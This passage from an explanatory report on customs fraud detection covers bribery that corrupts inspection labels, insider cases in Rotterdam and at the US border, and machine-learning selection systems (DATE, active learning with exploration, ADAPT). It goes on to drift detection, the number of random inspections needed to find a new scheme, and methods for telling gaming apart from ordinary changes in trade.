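GasyNet's risk score pointed in the right direction throughout. It rated the suspicious declarations as riskier, and the brokers had no need to lower the score or even know how it worked, because they had chosen the person who would act on it. Among the withheld declarations, the average score was 7.3, compared with 6.1 for the rest, yet customs sent only 4% of them for physical inspection, compared with 17%. (Part of that difference may be due to timing, as physical inspections became less common during these years.)

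Bribery can also distort the inspection results that a model learns from. Suppose two brokers each file 1,000 declarations, of which 300 are false, and honest inspectors detect 80% of false declarations. The first broker doesn't bribe anyone, so inspectors record 240 frauds. The second sends 200 of its false declarations to a bribed inspector, who records no fraud, and honest inspectors detect 80 of the other 100. A model trained on these results would rate the second broker one third as risky as the first.

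This is worse than the selective labels problem, where the authority at least knows which declarations it has not inspected. Here the records show that the declarations were inspected and found honest. Inspecting more of the second broker's declarations wouldn't help if the same inspector handled them.

Inspectors in Toamasina still recorded more fraud in suspicious inspector-broker pairs than elsewhere, so a model trained on these records would probably have ranked such declarations as riskier than average but understated their risk. Nobody has reported training such a model. An authority could leave out results from suspicious pairs, or give more weight to inspections whose random assignment it can verify. Even if some inspectors remain corrupt, fair random assignment spreads their false results across all brokers, so that no broker looks unusually safe.

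### Insiders in Rotterdam and at the American border

In 2017 a Rotterdam court sentenced a customs officer to 14 years in prison. He worked in the unit that selects containers for checks and removed his clients' containers from the selection in return for 7.5% of the value of the drugs inside (DutchNews, *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role in Rotterdam*, 2017). The court found him guilty over two shipments totalling 3,400 kilograms of cocaine (NL Times, *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam port*, 2017). It also gave another customs employee 43 months for selling customs computer data that helped traffickers move drugs (TaxLive).

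American border officers have sold a simpler service, letting traffickers' vehicles through their own lanes without inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced for Allowing Drug-Laden Vehicles*, Diego Bonillo used a hidden phone to tell traffickers which lane he would be working in. He let at least 15 vehicles through without inspection and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. His co-defendant, Jesse Clark Garcia, swapped duties to get into lanes he wasn't scheduled to work. HSToday's *Ex-CBP Officer Sentenced for Opening His Inspection Lane to Cartel Drug Smugglers*, which reprints the official announcement, adds that he falsely blamed technical faults for skipping checks that system alerts had required.

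Random assignment protects against bribery only if it happens after the evader's last chance to respond. In Toamasina, the software assigned the inspector after the broker had filed, so insiders had to tamper with the software. Assigning officers to lanes at random would not have stopped Bonillo, because drivers could still choose his lane once he knew it.

### Second checks and verifiable draws

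An authority can have a second team recheck some of an inspector's work. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) extends this idea in theoretical models where inspectors at each level audit the level below and report to the level above.

*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Madagascar between October 2018 and February 2019. Customs told inspectors that a separate unit would review their handling of certain high-risk declarations, chosen at random. Inspectors scanned more of these goods but did not report more fraud or collect more tax. Another random group of declarations came with detailed comments on the goods' likely value. Where GasyNet had not already given such advice, the comments raised reports of fraud by 3.1 percentage points and tax collected by about 1%. The gain in tax was smaller where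 more money was at stake, which is also where an inspector could expect a larger bribe.

The threat of review may have failed because inspectors didn't expect to be punished. Suppose an inspector can take a $500 bribe and would lose a job worth $55,000 if punished. By the formula for the deterrence threshold, rechecking 0.9% of declarations is enough to deter the bribe if every recheck exposes it and leads to dismissal. If only one in twenty exposed inspectors is dismissed, the rate has to be 18%. The trial also took place around a presidential election, when inspectors may have expected the head of customs to be replaced.

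Random assignment worked better when an outside company, GasyNet, ran it, but only for the declarations that reached GasyNet. Comparing those declarations with the list of cleared goods each day is therefore as important as the random assignment. GasyNet also produced the risk scores, so having it assign inspectors made the system more dependent on one company's honesty.

Testing for improbable pairs is cheap because it uses records that customs already holds, but insiders could adapt to it. In the earlier example, they could limit the inspector to 25 of the broker's declarations, just below the number that looks suspicious, and make the nine extra ones the most valuable. Testing high-duty declarations separately would make this harder. If 40 of the 200 carry high duty, random assignment should give the inspector about three of them, and would give 12 or more only about once in 22,000 times.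 No version of the test works if every inspector takes bribes, because brokers then have no reason to prefer one over another.

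## Machine-learning selection of imports and changing fraud

In Toamasina, bribed inspectors could have misled a model by recording false declarations as honest. Selective labels can mislead a model even when inspectors are honest. Researchers in South Korea measured the size of this effect by replaying years of import records from several African countries. They began with DATE, a model they built with the WCO and the Nigerian customs service.

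### Two predictions for every import

Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *DATE*, used records of 1.93 million Nigerian imports from 2013 to 2017. Nigerian officers inspected nearly all of them, so the records include results for imports that a risk scorer would normally have released. The model has four steps:

1. It reads the importer, broker, country, customs office, product code, quantity, weight, value and tax from each declaration. It adds ratios such as value per kilogram, and flags importers whose past fraud rate is in the top tenth.
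2. A hundred small decision trees turn this information into rules, such as "weighs more than 100 kg and contains more than five items". Each declaration matches one rule from each tree.
3. The model works out how much each rule matters for this importer and this product.
4. It predicts the probability of fraud and the extra revenue that an inspection would bring in.

The customs service can then rank imports by either prediction and inspect as many from the top as its officers can handle. Kim and colleagues trained the model on data up to 2016 and tested it on 2017, when 2.24% of the imports were fraudulent. The table shows what officers would have found by inspecting 1% of the 2017 imports.

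| How the 1% is chosen | Inspections that find fraud | Share of recoverable revenue found |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 3% | 15% |
| Importer's past fraud rate | 11% | 4% |
| Standard decision-tree model | 90% | 25% |
| DATE, ranked by probability of fraud | 93% | 45% |
| DATE, ranked by expected revenue | 82% | 49% |

The paper's abstract gives the 93% and 49% figures together, but they come from different rankings. Inspecting the top 10% of imports under either ranking would have found about 90% of the frauds and 89% of the revenue.

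A fault in the data makes these results less certain. For fraudulent imports, the records contained officers' corrected values, because the customs service could not extract the ones originally declared. The model therefore learned to recognise undervalued goods from values that were no longer too low. Fraudulent imports had values 66% higher than typical ones, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the corrections explain part of the difference. They tried rescaling the values to allow for this, but only a test on live declarations could show how much the fault affects the results.

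The model did well on importers that were not in its training data. In Delhi, evaders could defeat a score based on a firm's history by setting up a new firm, and Kim and colleagues suspect that some Nigerian importers also register again to escape a bad record. New importers had a fraud rate of 2.5%, compared with 1.6% for the most active ones. Inspecting the 5% of new importers' imports with the highest scores would still have caught 90% of their frauds, because the model could detect them from the goods, prices and weights.

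The researchers planned to introduce DATE in stages at two ports that handled about 41% of Nigeria's trade. They would first compare its predictions with inspection results, then show the predictions to officers, and only then reduce inspections. By March 2020, Nigeria had started analysing live import data at Tin Can Island Port, near Lagos (WCO, 2020). The WCO has since offered the model to all its members. *An analytic model for fraud detection and advanced online course* (WCO, 2022) announces a simpler version with a training course.

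### Highest scores only, or a mix

During the live pilot, the researchers found that drift could be "fatal" to the model's performance, but they give no figures from the pilot. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) studied the problem by replaying the records of three African countries, which they call M, N and T. All three had inspected nearly everything.

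The replay started with one month of complete results. The inspection rate then fell by 10 percentage points a week until it reached 10%. From then on, the system selected a tenth of each week's imports, received results only for those, and retrained on them. In one version, it always selected the imports with the highest fraud scores. In the others, it chose 90% of its inspections that way and used the remaining 10%, or 1% of all imports, for exploration.

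The last three columns give the revenue found as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections, averaged over the final 13 weeks.

| Country | Period | Imports | Fraud rate | Highest scores only | 10% random | 10% uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2013–2016 | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 60% | 62% | 61–62% |
| N | 2013–2017 | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83% | 84% | 84–85% |
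| T | 2015–2019 | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 16% | 57% | 58% |

In M and N, exploration made little difference, but it also did no harm. In T, the system without exploration ended up barely better than purely random inspections, which found 11%. Trade in T had changed a lot. For example, two countries supplied most of one group of clothing products in 2015, but by 2017 a third had become the main source.

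The system that chose only the highest-scoring imports repeatedly selected the same importers. Over the whole period, it inspected 410,949 imports from 1,392 importers. The mixed system made the same number of inspections, and the tenth of its inspections used for exploration alone covered 8,744 importers. Imports that only the first system selected had a fraud rate of 5.9%, below the national average.

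Kim and colleagues' figures imply that the exploratory inspections in T directly brought in about $7 million of the roughly $535 million collected by the mixed system. The system without exploration collected about $155 million, so almost all the benefit came from what the model learned from the exploratory inspections. Eight of the 59 shipments one importer made between January 2015 and August 2017 were fraudulent, but none of the 59 was inspected. An exploratory inspection then found a fraud, and the model later caught larger ones by the same importer. The mixed system inspected 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional fraud, while the system without exploration inspected only 74 of them.

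The more elaborate kind of exploration favours imports that the model is unsure about. If *s* is the predicted probability of fraud, the weight for uncertainty is

1 − 1.8 × |s − 0.5|

which is 1 for an import with a 50% probability and 0.14 for one with 2%. The method also favours imports with more revenue at stake, and avoids picking many similar ones. When Kim and colleagues used exploration alone, this worked much better than random inspection. In the mix, it was hardly better, and they advise customs services to start with random inspections.

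Random inspections have another advantage when evaders adapt. The model confidently rates a well-disguised scheme as honest, so looking for uncertain cases is a poor way to find one. Kim and colleagues recognise part of this problem. One version of their system switches to random exploration when its recent performance is poor, in case importers have worked out how the model selects imports, but they didn't test it against importers who had done so.

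### How ADAPT chooses the amount of exploration

The best amount of exploration varied widely. After 120 weeks it was 1% of inspections in M and 30% in T, which a customs service could not have known in advance. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, built a system called ADAPT that adjusts the share every week:

1. It converts each declaration into 16 numbers and compares the new week's imports with those of the previous four weeks. The result is a drift score between 0 and 1.
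2. It considers 21 possible shares of exploration, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5, and keeps those within 25 percentage points of the drift score.
3. It draws one of these shares at random, giving better odds to those that have worked well before.
4. After the inspections, it compares the proportion that found fraud with the average for earlier weeks, in which recent weeks count more. If the average is 40% and this week's figure is 44%, the share it used gets a reward of 10% and better odds next time.

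The drift score uses the earth mover's distance, which treats two sets of data as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. ADAPT divides this distance by the largest value it could take, which is the average distance of the old data from zero plus that of the new. Suppose each declaration had only one number, and the old ones were 1, 2 and 3 and the new ones 2, 3 and 4. Each old number has to move by 1, so the distance is 1. The averages are 2 and 3, so the score is 1/(2 + 3) = 0.2. ADAPT would then choose a share between 0% and 45%.

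Mai and colleagues tested ADAPT on the same three countries and a fourth, C, with 1.9 million imports from 2016 to 2019. They replaced DATE with a standard decision-tree model, used random exploration, and set the inspection rate at 10% (2% in M). The table gives the revenue found in the last six months, again as a share of the maximum possible.

| Country | Best fixed share of exploration | Revenue with that share | ADAPT | Highest scores only |
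|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| T | 10% | 64% | 57% | 11% |
| M | 0% | 97% | 89% | 97% |
| N | 0% | 78% | 75% | 78% |

The best fixed share is known only in hindsight, so ADAPT could hardly be expected to beat it. Compared with using only the highest scores, ADAPT did 3 points worse in N and 8 worse in M, where exploration wasn't needed, but 46 points better in T. The collapse in T also happened with a different model, so the problem wasn't specific to DATE. But a fixed share of 10% was the best in T and the second best in C, so a customs service that wants something simpler could start with that.

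ADAPT's drift score measures changes in declarations. An evader who copies an ordinary declaration leaves the score unchanged, while a new trade agreement could raise it without any change in fraud. In T, higher drift scores were correlated with worse results for the system that used only the highest scores (−0.55). The correlation was weaker in C (−0.23). The drift score is more useful as a warning that the model may be out of date than as evidence of a new scheme.

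### What a replay leaves out

All these experiments replay past records, so the importers in them cannot react to the model. They filed their declarations when officers inspected nearly everything. The evader in the earlier example, with a deterrence threshold of one third, would declare honestly under that policy but start evading if the inspection rate fell to 10%. Fraud would probably be more common than in the records, and some of it would take new forms.

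Exploration might then be more valuable, because new schemes would make old data go out of date sooner. But it might be less valuable if evaders abandoned a scheme soon after random inspections exposed it, because the model would have less time to use what it had learned.

The replays also assume that results arrive within a week and are correct, which was not always true in the American refund and Madagascar cases. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a model can fail by learning only from its own choices, even when nobody is trying to defeat it, but much weaker evidence of how much revenue a mixed system would collect in use.

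### Why accuracy figures can miss a new scheme

Officers had once inspected almost everything, so Kim and Mai could calculate how much fraud each system missed. A customs service that inspects 5% of imports cannot do this. The table below shows a hypothetical service that receives 100,000 declarations a year and inspects 5,000. In the second column, new evaders use a scheme that the model rates as safe. In the third, existing evaders switch to that scheme.

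| | Before | New evaders arrive | Existing evaders switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds found in 5,000 inspections | 1,000 | 1,000 | 525 |
| Inspections that find fraud | 20% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Frauds among 95,000 released declarations | 250 | 725 | 725 |
| Share of all fraud caught | 80% | 58% | 42% |

The customs service sees only the first two rows, which don't change when new evaders arrive. When existing evaders switch, the service finds less fraud, which could just as well mean that its inspections have deterred people.

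More sophisticated accuracy measures don't help. The usual test is to set aside some past inspection results and check whether the model can predict them. None of those results involve the new scheme, so a model that misses every case of it can still score perfectly. This is the selective labels problem again, and the customs service can avoid it only by inspecting some declarations it would otherwise release.

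### How many random inspections are enough?

The new scheme in the example accounts for 475 of the 95,000 released declarations, or 0.5%. If officers inspect *n* of these declarations at random, the chance that they find at least one case is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, *n* has to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.995), which comes to 598 inspections. Rarer schemes need many more.

| Share of released declarations that use the scheme | Random inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
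|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the total number of declarations, which puts small countries at a disadvantage. Randomly inspecting 1% of imports would mean about 160 inspections a week in T, so it would take less than four weeks to reach 598. In M, it would mean about 20 a week and take seven months.

The calculation assumes that officers recognise the scheme whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they need 1,197 inspections. One case may be enough to alert an experienced officer but not to train a model. A 95% chance of finding at least ten cases requires about 3,100 inspections.

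A customs service needs fewer random inspections if it knows where a fraud scheme is concentrated. Suppose the scheme accounts for 0.5% of released declarations, and all the cases are in one tenth of them, such as those from one port. The scheme then makes up 5% of that group, and 59 random inspections there give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. But if the service picks the wrong port, it will find nothing. The safest plan is to inspect some declarations at random in every group and add more inspections where there is reason for suspicion.

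If 598 random inspections find no case of a scheme that officers would recognise, the customs service can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.5% of released declarations use it. Inspecting another 598 of the highest-scoring declarations would not justify that conclusion.

### Learning when every case has a chance of selection

Always choosing the highest scores can leave a model wrong even if fraud never changes. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show this with simulated insurance claims. Each claim has two characteristics, *x₁* and *x₂*, which range from 0 to 1, and its probability of fraud is

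1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂))

The insurer has to learn the weights θ₁ and θ₂, both of which are really 1. Because it always investigates the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud, it keeps picking claims where both characteristics equal 1. It can learn only the sum of the weights from those claims, since weights of 2 and 0 give the same 88% probability of fraud as the true weights. For a claim with only the second characteristic, however, the true weights give a 73% probability of fraud, while weights of 2 and 0 give 50%.

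In 50 simulations of 1,000 investigations each, the weights estimated under this rule settled at the wrong values. Revelas and colleagues also tried selecting claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. Every claim then had some chance of selection, and the estimates approached the true weights.

They call a rule consistent if it eventually learns the right weights. They prove that it will if the full record of investigations is enough to work out the weights. They conjecture that this holds when the investigated claims keep varying enough to separate the effect of each characteristic. Giving every claim some chance of selection is a natural way to get that variation.

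Their rule can be expensive, though. Suppose an insurer can investigate only one of ten claims. The model correctly gives one claim a 50% probability of fraud and each of the other nine a 5% probability.

| Rule | Chance of choosing the riskiest claim | Chance of finding fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest score | 100% | 50% |
| 90% highest score, 10% random | 91% | 46% |
| In proportion to predicted probability | 53% | 29% |

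A mix like the one Kim and colleagues tested also gives every claim a chance of selection and costs much less here. Investigators would learn about unusual claims more slowly, because they would investigate fewer of them.

The result also depends on the weights never changing and on fraud not responding to earlier investigations. Neither condition holds when evaders adapt. The simulations support keeping some randomness in customs selection, but they don't show that a model will catch up with evaders who deliberately adapt to it.

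### Finding a change in one part of the data

A new scheme usually affects a small part of trade, perhaps one product from one country. An overall measure like ADAPT's can easily miss such local drift. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, propose a way to look for it with few labels.

Their method divides the labels it can afford between two tasks. It spends some near past cases where the model's predictions were badly wrong, in case those errors are the start of a pattern. It spends the rest on parts of the data that it hasn't checked for a long time. It then tracks the size or the spread of the prediction errors with a moving average,

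new average = 0.2 × latest value + 0.8 × old average

counting only increases above the normal level, and raises an alarm when the average passes a limit.

In simulations with 20 labels per time step, the method detected a change affecting 1% of the possible range of inputs 39% sooner on average than random sampling did. Pyeon and colleagues recommend using 20% to 50% of the labels on neglected areas. The lower end of that range worked better for small, weak changes.

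Even so, detection could be slow. In the simplest test, with half the labels spent on neglected areas, a change three times as large as the normal noise took 21 steps to detect, or about 430 labels. A change the same size as the noise took 147 steps. The researchers had set the alarm to go off by mistake once every 200 steps on average, so an alarm after 147 steps would be weak evidence of a real change.

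The method would need adapting for customs. It predicts a number, such as a price, from other numbers, and it chooses exactly which combination of values to check next, but an officer can only inspect goods that someone has imported. Importers and product codes also form far more combinations than the simulations had. Pyeon and colleagues applied the method to British electricity prices, where nobody was trying to evade it. Still, a customs service could easily borrow the idea of making an inspection more likely the longer a group has gone without one.

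### Telling gaming from ordinary changes in trade

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) offers a starting point for finding the cause, although it compares different people at one time instead of following the same people over time. Its main example is US health insurers, which receive more money when they report more illness among their customers.

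In their model, each insurer chooses the rate of illness *d* that it reports in order to maximize

payment for d − λ × cost of exaggerating by (d − true rate)

where λ measures how unwilling the insurer is to cheat. Nobody can calculate λ from the reports alone, because the true rate is unknown. But it is possible to rank insurers by λ, by estimating what each would have reported about the other's customers.

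The same reasoning could apply to customs brokers. Suppose 5% of one broker's consignments really qualify for a low-duty product code, compared with 12% of another's.

| | Truly qualify | Declared as qualifying | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First broker | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Second broker | 12% | 13.7% | 1.7 points |

If the second broker had handled the first broker's consignments, it would have declared only 6.7% of them as qualifying, even though it looks worse when the two are judged by what they declare. A customs service could estimate that share from similar goods that both brokers handle.

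Chang and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data on 20 insurers whose customers differed a lot. After seven audits, their best method had found an average of 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for a method that looks for unusual records. Their method had no advantage when the insurers had similar customers. They also ranked American states by how much doctors and hospitals seemed to exaggerate diabetes diagnoses. States with more for-profit providers tended to rank higher, as one would expect, but most of the correlations were too weak to rule out chance.

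The method assumes that gaming explains every remaining difference between two otherwise similar groups, and that the information used to match them is true. The second assumption is a serious weakness in customs, because an importer who lies about the price may also lie about the weight and origin.

To separate gaming from ordinary changes over time, a customs service needs a date when its selection changed, which retraining provides, and a comparison group where it didn't. Suppose the service introduces a new model at port A that gives high scores to cheap shoes, and keeps the old model at port B for a few months. It also inspects some shoes at random at both ports, before and after the change. Suppose average declared prices at port A then rise.

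| Explanation | Declared prices at B | Undervaluation in random inspections at A | Undervaluation in random inspections at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes have become more expensive everywhere | Rise | No change | No change |
| Importers at A have become more honest | No change | Falls | No change |
| Importers at A declare just enough to pass | No change | No change | No change |
| Evaders have moved from A to B | Fall | Falls | Rises |

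Declared prices alone can't distinguish the second explanation from the third, and results from port A alone can't distinguish the second from the fourth. Several of the explanations could also be true at once. A cluster of prices just above the level that triggers a high score would be further evidence for the third explanation, just as the cluster of shipments below the inspection limit was evidence in the Philippines.

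Such a test needs more random inspections than finding a single case does. If undervaluation at port A fell from 10% of shoe consignments to 5%, the service would need about 435 random inspections there before the change and another 435 after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the fall from random variation.
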